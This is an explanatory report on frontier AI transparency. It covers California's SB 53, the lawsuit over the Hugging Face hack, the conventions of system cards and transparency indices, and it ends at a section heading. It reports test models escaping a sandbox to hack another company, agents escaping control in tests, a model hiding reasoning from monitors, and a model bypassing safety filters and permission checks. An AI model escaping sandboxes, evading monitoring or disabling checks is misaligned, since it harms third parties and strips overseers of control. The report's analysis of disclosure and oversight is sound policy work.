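Developers often use a model internally before selling it, or without ever selling it. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving it to someone mainly for development or testing doesn't count. For internal use, large frontier developers must instead send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk.

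The public can't obtain the internal-use summaries through a records request, and within the office only staff with a specific need may read them. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report with combined and anonymized information on critical safety incidents, but the report doesn't have to cover these summaries. A company's framework has to cover how it intends to manage the risks of internal use, so outsiders can read its plans but not what its assessments concluded. The office receives a summary, whereas the AI Office in Europe gets the full Model Report.

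In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from a sandbox, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of SB 53, a California law. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident.

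The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" helps explain this. Two of its four categories, theft of a model's weights and loss of control, require death or bodily injury. A third requires harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A serious break-in at another company can easily fail to meet any of these conditions.

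OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to extend it to frontier models still in training or evaluation. According to Constantin, the company wants developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. In *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that McCandlish of Anthropic emphasized a different gap, blaming reliance on the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Lowering the threshold would probably not have been enough, because the incident would still have had to fit one of the four categories, a problem that OpenAI's proposal addresses more directly.

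The European code has broader wording on incidents. Signatories must track them throughout a model's life and report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that their model was involved. It is less clear how far this binds a developer whose model has never been on the EU market. A Model Report isn't due until a model goes on sale there, so for an internal model the AI Office may have only the six-month outlook in its predecessor's report.

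### Which models does SB 53 cover?

Computation from the original training run and any later training by the developer counts toward the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is a rough proxy for capability, chosen partly to exempt smaller companies. It works only if the most capable models are also trained with the most computation.

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI can do. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan has access to the company's records. IT之家 reports that McCandlish attributed much of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms as well as more computation.

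SB 53 does not require a transparency report for most of the Claude models of 2026, even though Anthropic publishes long system cards for them. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of a larger model it has trained or begun to train, in which case it needs a framework for that model. On a plain reading, the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, like the reporting requirement, applies only to frontier models as the law defines them. A company could therefore publish two system cards that look the same but face the special penalty for a misleading risk claim in only one of them.

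Readers usually can't tell which kind of card they have. IT之家 notes that the large laboratories generally keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish conceded that disclosing Anthropic's had a downside. Outside estimates can be far off. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that in late November Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put leading frontier models at roughly 10²⁷ operations. That is more than ten times what most of the 2026 Claude models used. Both figures can be right if other companies train much larger models, but a legislator who relied on Sacks's figure would expect SB 53 to cover far more frontier models than it does.

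Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that the threshold for large developers be 10²⁵, the figure in the European Act. McCandlish expects this to bring more Claude models under regulation and accepts that. Sacks objects that the threshold would impose costs on smaller developers and favor the best-funded laboratories. McCandlish's reference to large developers suggests that the rule would keep a revenue test, which would weaken that objection.

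The experts who drafted the European safety chapter warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might exceed the lower threshold of 10²⁵ within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier. A threshold based on computation can include too many ordinary models and still miss an unusually efficient one. The experts suggested that the Commission consider thresholds based on capability. These would fit the purpose better, but someone, at present usually the developer, would have to test a model to know whether the rules applied to it.

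By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definition. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The current definition makes this fairly easy for companies to predict but hard for outsiders to verify.

### New York's law and the first disputes

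New York was considering a similar bill, the RAISE Act, at the same time. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that California enacted its law first, after lobbying by technology companies had weakened it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's. According to her announcement, large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee the developers. These duties were to begin on January 1, 2027, so they did not apply to the reports developers published in 2026.

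Only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, which are at most $1 million per violation. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties can't sue over a missing or false report. The penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers are also banned from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the act sets no fine for doing so.

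SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company writes the promises, and vague ones are harder to enforce. In an early complaint, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for a model with such strong cyberattack skills. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

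The largest case so far relies on older laws. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. In the first, the state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. The state seeks $2,500 per violation, court orders and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct.

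The Unfair Competition Law has no computation threshold and applies whether or not a model is on sale. It may therefore cover safety claims that SB 53 does not, including claims about a model still in testing. The investigation has also revealed information that the public reports had not made clear. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. That figure is not a count of confirmed attacks on outsiders.

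Bonta says the full extent of the problem is still unknown. His office complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack. He also said the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem every major laboratory had found. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

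## How do the conventions of the form shape the content?

Scholars of rhetoric use "genre" to mean any recurring answer to a recurring situation, not only a type of novel or film. For example, employers often have to recommend people who are leaving, and they have settled on a reference letter that states how long they worked with the person, praises some of the person's abilities and ends with a recommendation. These expected parts save the writer effort and help the reader find information. They also affect what the letter includes, because the writer tries to put something in every part and may leave out a fact that fits none of them.

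System cards respond to a recurring situation, the release of a powerful model to people who have some reason to worry about it. Cyrek (2026), in *Coordinating Meaning with AI System Cards*, a doctoral dissertation at Liberty University, calls the cards an emerging genre that researchers have neglected. Cyrek chose from cards collected between 2023 and 2025, sorted their content by theme, and looked for what the companies implied about risk and about their own role as stewards of AI. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, read eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and found a common sequence in which the company reduces its test results to scores and labels, ties them to an internal policy, adds selected tables and caveats, and presents the release as acceptable. Each study depends on one reader's judgment, but anyone can check the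 conventions it describes against the cards of 2026.

### Headings from the safety framework

Anthropic opens the test results in its September card with a chapter called "RSP evaluations", after its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chapter's headings follow the policy's concerns: chemical and biological weapons, autonomy and alignment risk. Some of the biology tests appear under the names of the two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, describes a framework as a promise about later documents. It names the risks and the decisions that depend on them, so whoever writes the card starts with a partial outline. This makes it hard for a company to skip biology when the results are bad, and it lets readers find the same subject across cards.

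A harm that the framework doesn't name has no set section in the report. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) traces how OpenAI has treated persuasion. The company's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories, each rated from low to critical. Samadi notes that persuasion was the only category rated medium rather than low in the GPT-4o card, so it set the model's overall rating.

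In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories, saying the framework was for severe harms, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse, for which it published no thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI brought the subject back as "harmful manipulation" in a separate framework, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The difference was that regulators now had a say in the list, as Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown.

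Google's safety documents gained a heading for harmful manipulation in 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for it to its framework that September, and the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, included it among the risks assessed.

Maynard identifies four filters that affect whether a risk stays in a company's self-written framework: how severe it is, how easily the company can measure it, whether anyone can audit it, and how much addressing it would hurt the company's competitive position. The gradual loss of people's ability to think critically ranks low on at least severity and ease of measurement. Cyrek found that the cards shared a vocabulary that put catastrophes first and omitted harms of this kind.

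Limiting a framework to catastrophes is defensible. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers only severe risks from powerful capabilities, and the company presents it as a complement to its other work on responsible AI. The problem arises when the whole model card follows the framework's outline. Anthropic has partly avoided this. Its September card also has sections on child safety, eating disorders and election integrity, and a 27-page chapter on the model's possible welfare.

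A threshold doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. In a test of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to show differences between current models and used simulated people as targets. Readers still learn that Anthropic ran the test and couldn't draw a conclusion from it.

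### Comparison with the previous model

Five of the seven points at the start of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compare the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons help readers interpret scores on unfamiliar tests, which mean little by themselves. They can also show where the new model is worse. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, and less likely to put incriminating information there. Both changes make the model harder to monitor.

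A relative improvement doesn't show how good the new model is. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behavior, but the number could have fallen from 10 to 5 or from 1,000 to 500. OpenAI's result for instructions hidden in outside material is more informative because it gives the actual rates. Resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of about 18, to roughly two in every 1,000.

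The choice of test questions can also favor the newer model. OpenAI built one set of test conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly. For another, it had attacker models write jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) aimed at past GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that lower scores for the older models are therefore expected.

This effect can be strong. Suppose that Larch's old and new chatbots each mishandle 10% of requests, and that their failures are unrelated. Larch collects 100 requests that the old chatbot mishandled and tests both chatbots on them. The old one scores 0 and the new one about 90, although neither is better overall. Successive models usually share many weaknesses, so the real effect must be smaller. OpenAI also took half of its jailbreaks from an attacker it had not used in training. This checks whether Astra has only learned to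 resist one attacker's methods, but it probably doesn't remove the bias against the older models.

A developer can also change the model it compares against. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz accuses Google of switching between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro so that Argon always wins, most clearly in the results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The reason may be innocent, such as a missing score for one of the older models, but readers need both comparisons to judge. In the September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 in an automated audit, but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Reporting only one of those comparisons would have given a different impression.

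Sometimes much of the safety argument depends on the comparison. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argued that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new alignment properties of concern. This avoids a lot of repetition, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to the assessment of Opus 5. Within weeks, incidents in cybersecurity tests made Anthropic less certain about alignment risk. Anyone relying on the July argument then had to ask whether the new doubts also applied to Fable 5.

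### Tables in the style of a research paper

OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards look like scientific papers, with numbered sections, charts and error bars. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how much a score might change with a different sample of similar prompts. This usefully discourages readers from making much of a small difference. In the image tests, for example, Astra did worse than Sol on hateful content, but OpenAI notes that the difference was not statistically significant.

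A confidence interval says nothing about mistakes in the setup. On September 22, nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI replaced Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical tests, because it had configured the earlier runs wrongly. A wrong number in a table looks as exact as a right one. (Whether the tests measure the danger in the first place is a separate problem.)

The columns of a table may also come from different experiments. In the September card, Anthropic generally takes scores for other companies' models from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards. Google does something similar, and Samadi credits it with disclosing this in a methodology supplement to the Gemini 3 Pro card. But a reader who sees only the table will probably assume that one team ran every model the same way.

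Cyrek thinks the scientific style protects developers, and describes them as using "empiricism as a shield" while trying to build trust. The style does give a card authority it hasn't fully earned. Scientists usually publish enough of their method for others to repeat the work, and a journal chooses reviewers who don't work for the authors. A system card often lacks the exact prompts and settings, and the company chooses the reviewers. Still, critics can challenge specific results in a table much more easily than a general claim that the model performed well.

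### "No evidence" and "cannot rule out"

In the Astra card, OpenAI says it has "not seen evidence" that the model hides secret reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. In the September card, Anthropic says it has "not found evidence" of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. Careful scientists use this wording, which is more honest than declaring that no danger exists. How much it should reassure readers depends on how hard the company looked and whether its search could have found a problem.

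If testers attack a safeguard 300 times and fail every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. After 30 failed attempts, it could be almost 10%. Both figures assume that real attackers resemble the testers, which is optimistic. Secret reasoning is even harder to search for, because a model that does it well will produce text that looks normal.

OpenAI found no secret reasoning in Astra. It concludes that if Astra can't reason in secret, it can probably evade monitoring only on tasks that need little reasoning. This is plausible, but it bases a limit on the risk on a failure to find secret reasoning. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a general caution to the alignment section that the lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

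Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon uses a phrase that reverses the burden of proof. As Mowshowitz quotes it, Google "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the company's thresholds for cyberattacks, biological information and evading human oversight. Uncertainty here is a reason to add protections, as it was for Anthropic in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Samadi considers Anthropic's decision good practice because the company acted on its doubt.

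The phrase "can't rule out" doesn't give a probability. A company could use it for something that has a 2% chance of being true or a 60% chance. Google's wording is also vague about distance, because a model that may be "approaching" a threshold could be just below it or merely hard to measure.

Samadi distinguishes general disclaimers, which protect the company, from caveats attached to a particular test, which help the reader judge how far to trust the result. OpenAI's card for its earlier model o1 includes a caveat of the second, more useful kind, that the scores were a lower bound because more prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more ability.

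### Selected anecdotes

Anecdotes give readers an idea of what a category such as "misaligned behavior" means in practice. In the September card, Anthropic describes how an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and reported it "for transparency". Readers can disagree with the rating because the card describes the event. Google's report on Argon includes a passage of reasoning in which the model decides against tampering with a compiler. As Mowshowitz quotes it, Argon reasoned that if it tampered, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The passage shows that the model's stated motive was to protect its reputation, which a score could not have shown.

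Readers can't infer a frequency from an example that the company picked. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 card that its examples were illustrations and that one example could not show the full range of a problem. The best fix is to print a rate beside the example. Anthropic does this for cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or launched helper agents with permission checks turned off, which occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. Readers would still need the number of completions to estimate the total, since a rate just under 0.01% could mean almost 1,000 cases in ten million completions.

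### The closing risk rating

A single rating commits the company to a judgment that outsiders can later hold against it. It is also easy for busy readers to remember, but Samadi worries that they will forget the threshold, the test and the effort behind it.

A broad label can also stay the same while the risk changes. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic rated alignment risk as "very low", but added that it was higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The label alone would not have shown the increase. Because these labels are only one or two words long, a small error can change the reported rating. The summary of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at first rated alignment risk as "low", and Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on June 25, sixteen days after publication.

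Labels from different companies are not on a common scale. OpenAI calls Astra's cybersecurity capability "Critical", while Anthropic calls the alignment risk of Mythos 5.1 "low". These ratings concern different dangers. They also treat safeguards differently: "Critical" describes what Astra can do before safeguards are considered, while "low" describes the harm Anthropic expects with its safeguards in place. A journalist who compared the labels might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had released the far more dangerous model. Meta's report on its model Muse Spark, which Samadi praises, avoids part of this confusion by assessing the risk both before and after safeguards.

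According to Mowshowitz, Google's model card for Argon gives an even shorter verdict on its attack testing: the results "satisfied required launch thresholds". Outsiders can see from this that Google followed its procedure, but not what the testers managed to do.

### Publication on launch day

Companies usually publish the card when they release the model. OpenAI promised in *Path to Astra* to give details of Astra's safety testing "in the model's system card at launch", and it published the card on September 3, the day it released the model. Customers therefore had the evidence when deciding whether to use the model.

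The custom also makes a missing card noticeable. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, although the company had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. On April 2, a spokesperson said that the model had gone through testing before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but Google still had not published one a week later.

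The disadvantage is that the public sees the argument only after the company has acted on it. Launch dates also put pressure on writers, and some errors in the cards look like the result of haste. When Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card, its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, did not match the latest version of the group's report. Anthropic corrected the card the next day.

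A document written for launch day also contains little information about what happens afterwards. Samadi found that most of the documents mentioned monitoring after release, but few gave incident rates or explained what would make the company change its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic update their cards, but mostly to correct them or cover product changes.

When a company releases a model in stages, it isn't obvious which day counts as the launch. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* reports that Google introduced Argon to trusted cybersecurity partners on September 30, 2026. The general release came about two weeks later. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of all the company's cards, dates the Argon card October 13, which is consistent with the general release. The next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, also went first to selected security experts, according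 to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. A copy of the index with entries up to November 5 lists no Carbon card. Limiting access is a sensible precaution, but if the card comes only with the general release, the first outsiders use the model before the public can read about its risks.

### Candor or self-protection?

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied the wider language that the cards draw on. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "trust", and took the top 25 results for each company. The 75 documents, collected by July 2025, were 38 blog-style updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages. Two of the researchers developed a set of themes, and one of them applied it to every document. Because most of the texts are posts and essays, the results are better evidence about how these companies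 talk than about system cards.

De and colleagues found that the companies presented safety as a responsibility shared with users, governments and civil society, but left it unclear who would answer for actual harm. The companies also described safety as a process that is never finished. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that there is a limit to what it can learn in a laboratory. De and colleagues think such statements give companies room to excuse failures. OpenAI uses similar language in the Astra card, where it responds to the model's reduced monitorability by saying that it takes the trend seriously and is continuing to investigate.

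Comparisons with other industries were also common. Anthropic likened AI evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. De and colleagues think such comparisons make AI seem both momentous and manageable. The comparisons are also somewhat flattering to the companies, because an aircraft maker, unlike an AI company, has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a plane.

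A more charitable reading fits much of the same evidence. No laboratory can foresee everything that millions of people will do with a model, so OpenAI's statement is true whatever its purpose. Cards may look like scientific papers because researchers write them. Samadi argues that the missing evidence does not prove bad faith, since companies have commercial secrets and security to protect. De and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretations can't be generalized.

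A study of wording can't establish motive. That would require comparing what a company knew with what it published, as METR did for Anthropic's August risk report. But a phrase that sounds more reassuring than the evidence warrants can mislead readers whether its author was being careful or evasive.

### Do 200 pages inform or bury?

The September card is long mainly because Anthropic ran a lot of tests, and it covers some subjects in far more detail than others. Going by its table of contents, it has 49 pages on alignment, 40 on capabilities and 31 on the risks covered by the scaling policy. The account of the training data and process takes up less than one page. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly noted about the June card that Anthropic had not disclosed the model's size, architecture, training data or training methods.

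The length mostly helps a specialist looking for one test, but everyone else has to skip parts. Even Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards regularly and at great length, wrote of the June card that at 319 pages you have to "skip over various things". The review of its successor, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, focused on what had changed. This is an efficient way to read, but a weakness that persists from one card to the next may get little attention after its first appearance.

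Samadi adds that a thick report can make readers confident before they understand its limits, and that a clear path from test to decision matters more than page count. Whether a long card buries bad news depends largely on its summary. Anthropic's four-page September summary includes several unwelcome results, such as the model's reduced honesty under pressure. Accusing the company of burying a finding would be fair if the finding appeared only on page 130.

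Google instead splits the material between a short model card and a longer safety report. For Argon, the card is 14 pages and the report is 217. Mowshowitz welcomed the split but complained that readers had no way to tell what many of the scores in the safety report meant. The card is easier to read and share, but Samadi noted with Gemini 3 Pro that if only the card circulates, readers see the conclusion without the reasons for it.

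Companies also shorten cards by relying on older ones. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the safety approach as largely the same as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Readers of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) have to turn to the previous model's card for the architecture and training data. This spares regular readers the repetition, but a newcomer may have to open two or three documents to understand one model.

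### From fixed PDF to editable web page

Anthropic still publishes its cards as PDFs, which have page numbers and don't change once downloaded. When it revises a card, it posts a new file at a new address and lists the changes at the front. An earlier version of the June card can therefore stay online alongside a later one, and a reader with only one link may not know the other version exists.

A web page such as the Astra card is easy to search, and a correction reaches everyone who opens the link. But the text behind a citation can change. Anyone who quoted Astra's HealthBench scores in mid-September cited figures that are no longer in the main text. On September 9, OpenAI also removed a chart that it thought might confuse readers. The page still gives September 3 as its publication date, although OpenAI has since added appendices on other products. OpenAI explains these edits in a dated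 change log, but readers learn less from a log entry than they would from the deleted chart.

The Astra card's comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores OpenAI published at launch. To cite such a figure precisely, a writer has to give the model, the card and the date they read it.

Google gives readers less help with this. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a web card, carries a notice that model cards "may be updated from time to time", and so do the company's PDF cards. The company's index shows one date per card and no list of versions. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Fortune reported on in April 2025, is June 27, 2025. A reader can't tell from the index when the first version of the card appeared, or how long the model was available without a card.

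Some revisions reflect a change in the product rather than a mistake. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic replaced its description of one set of safeguards because the safeguards had changed. It also removed a footnote about models running the earlier version. Customers need the new description, but people investigating the decision to release the model on June 9 need the old one, so a company that wants to serve both has to keep every version available.

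Outsiders have begun to keep their own copies of model card pages. ConductAtlas (2026) compared the July 6 and August 7, 2026 versions of a Google model card page and stored a digital fingerprint of each that would reveal any later alteration. The only change it reported was a trivial edit to a list of Google's latest model cards. A reader who had only the August page could not have known that the edit was trivial.

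## Which subjects get documented and which are left out?

Several research groups have counted the subjects that appear in AI documentation. Their samples range from the flagship models of 13 companies to more than 32,000 model cards, and the groups differ on how much a developer has to say before a subject counts as covered. Their percentages are therefore hard to compare, but they find the same gaps.

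### Cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts a public library where anyone can upload a model with a card. Most models there are far smaller than Claude or GPT. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang and colleagues (2024) analyzed 32,111 of the cards. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation.

Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Adding the cards was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a good card increases a model's downloads, though it doesn't show that the section on limitations contributes.

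Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, marked each of 11 subjects in 100 Hugging Face model cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation scores. About 65% addressed safety evaluation and about 60% addressed bias, often superficially. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how well anyone can explain the model's outputs.

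The high figure for evaluation scores conflicts with what Liang and colleagues found, probably because the samples differ. Their collection of 32,111 cards is bound to include many written with little care. Inconsistent headings also make counting harder. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so a program that searches for one standard heading will miss a lot of material.

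In a third study, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026 for words related to safety. All but two had a card, and 85% had an explicit license. About 75% had safety-specific fields, but only 21% had documentation that referred to an acceptable-use policy.

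The amount of safety wording depended mostly on who made the model. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. This doesn't contradict the download experiment, because Chae and colleagues compared models that were all popular already and counted safety words rather than measuring the general quality of the card. Both results are consistent with users rewarding documentation but paying little attention to its safety content.

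Keyword counts are a crude measure. The phrase "may generate harmful content" counts as much as a real test result, and Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections consist of such disclaimers. Companies that release many versions of a model also tend to reuse their text, so the 500 cards don't represent 500 separate decisions about what to disclose.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

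The most thorough count, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), checked 13 companies, rather than individual cards, against 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of the indicators, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release. The index assessed each company on its flagship model as of May 2025.

Two members of the team independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then correct mistakes or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

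| Subject | Average share of available points |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |
| Release, versions and terms of use | 69% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Safeguards in the model itself | 37% |
| Risks | 32% |
| How the company acquired its training data | 31% |
| Who uses the model, and its effects | 29% |
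| Computation and energy | 26% |
| Amount and type of usage | 25% |
| Size and content of the training data | 15% |

Companies published capability results far more often than risk results, although the two subjects' averages in the table are fairly close. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations when they released their model, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) did the same for risk evaluations. The average for capabilities is low because that subject also includes disclosures that are harder to make. Only two companies released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the capability tests. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so some high scores may reflect memorization.

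Companies also listed risks and safeguards more often than they reported measurements of them. Nine named the risks they had considered, but four published results. Eight listed the safeguards they had trained into the model, but only three reported how well those safeguards worked.

### Did companies become less open in 2025?

The average score fell by about 17 points from 58 in 2024. Much of this fall comes from changes in what the team measured and whom it assessed.

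Of the 100 indicators, Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones, adapted 36 from old ones and kept only nine unchanged. Some became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Others became easier. For example, the team asked for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Because the indicators changed so much, the drop in score from 58 to 41 doesn't necessarily mean that companies disclosed less.

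The list of companies changed too. Nine companies appear in both years.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The average for these nine fell from about 55 to about 49, a drop of six points. The rest of the fall comes from the companies that left and the four that joined. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the newcomers were Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, and their average was below 22. (Elsewhere in the paper, Anthropic has 43 points and Meta 28, but only the figures in the table produce the reported average of 40.69.)

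The team also changed how it collected information. In 2024, every company wrote its own report for the Index, and many disclosed new information in it. In 2025, only seven companies wrote reports, and the team searched public sources for the other six. Anthropic and Mistral were among those six, so their lower scores may partly reflect the change of method, although Anthropic commented on the team's draft. Mistral's flagship in 2025 was also a closed model, whereas the model assessed in 2024 was one that anyone could download.

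The clearest evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs reported training one model on 1.2 trillion tokens but gave no figure for the next. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. These companies became less open, but the industry as a whole changed less than the headline suggests.

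The 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), published in October, still treated it as current and urged care in comparing the two scores. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a broad annual survey of the field with a confusingly similar name, also reports the 58 and 40. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) repeats them from the AI Index without mentioning the new indicators. Readers who see "2026" on such an article may think the scores come from a newer measurement of transparency.

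Wan and colleagues expect the next edition to show more openness about training data, because the EU's AI Act requires a public summary of it. They designed several of the 2025 indicators to match the official template for that summary.

### Effort and exposure

Effort and reward explain part of the pattern. Every company in the Index publishes terms of use, which its lawyers have to write anyway and which may protect it in court. Capability scores help sell the model. Measuring the overlap between training data and tests, by contrast, takes work and can make those scores look less impressive.

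But effort can't be the whole explanation. A company presumably knows roughly what it spent on building its flagship model and could state the figure in one line, yet only IBM and Writer did. IBM put the total for its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Such a figure is easy to publish, but competitors can learn something from it.

Some developers give away more than others by disclosing the same fact. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards in the Atlas describe the model's architecture. In the Index, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can inspect its structure, so its developer gives away little by describing it, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own servers may reveal a trade secret.

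Companies also differ in how much they gain from disclosure. The four in the Index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with about 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A plausible explanation is that business customers ask for more information. A bank that builds a product on a model takes on some of the legal risk and can question the developer before it signs a contract, while few people who use a free chatbot will ask where its training data came from. However, four companies are a small group, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

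These pressures do not determine what a company discloses. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources used to build its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Chae and colleagues also found that safety wording varied by developer. A company's last card is probably the best guide to what its next one will leave out.

### Safety results for Chinese models

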